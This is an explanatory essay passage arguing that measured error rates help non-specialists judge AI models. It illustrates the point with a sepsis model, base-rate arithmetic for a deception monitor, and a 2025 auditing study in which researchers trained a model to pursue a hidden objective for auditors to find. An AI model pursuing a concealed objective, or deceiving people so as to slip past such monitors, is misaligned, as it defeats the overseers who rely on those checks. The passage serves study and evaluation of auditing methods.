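For many decisions, measured error rates are more useful to a non-specialist than mechanistic explanations. A sepsis model that reads vital signs and lab values is unlikely to behave differently because it is being tested. A hospital manager can compare two such models by how many cases each misses and how many false alarms it raises, and can repeat the comparison on the hospital's own patients without the developer's help. A statement about either model's features would be harder to check, and the manager would still need to know how those features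 affect the number of missed cases.

People who use tools based on a model's internals also need to know the tools' error rates. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 conversations for signs of deception, and 100 of them are deceptive. If the monitor detects 90% of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. A manager who heard only that the monitor detects 90% of deceptive conversations would trust each alarm far too much.

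Researchers can measure specialists' error rates in the same way, by hiding a known fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only chat with the model did not. Because the successful teams also searched the training data, the exercise doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped. Repeating it with many faults, and with some models that have none, would show how often auditors miss a problem or report one that isn't there. A regulator or hospital manager could use those error rates without understanding the model's internal features.
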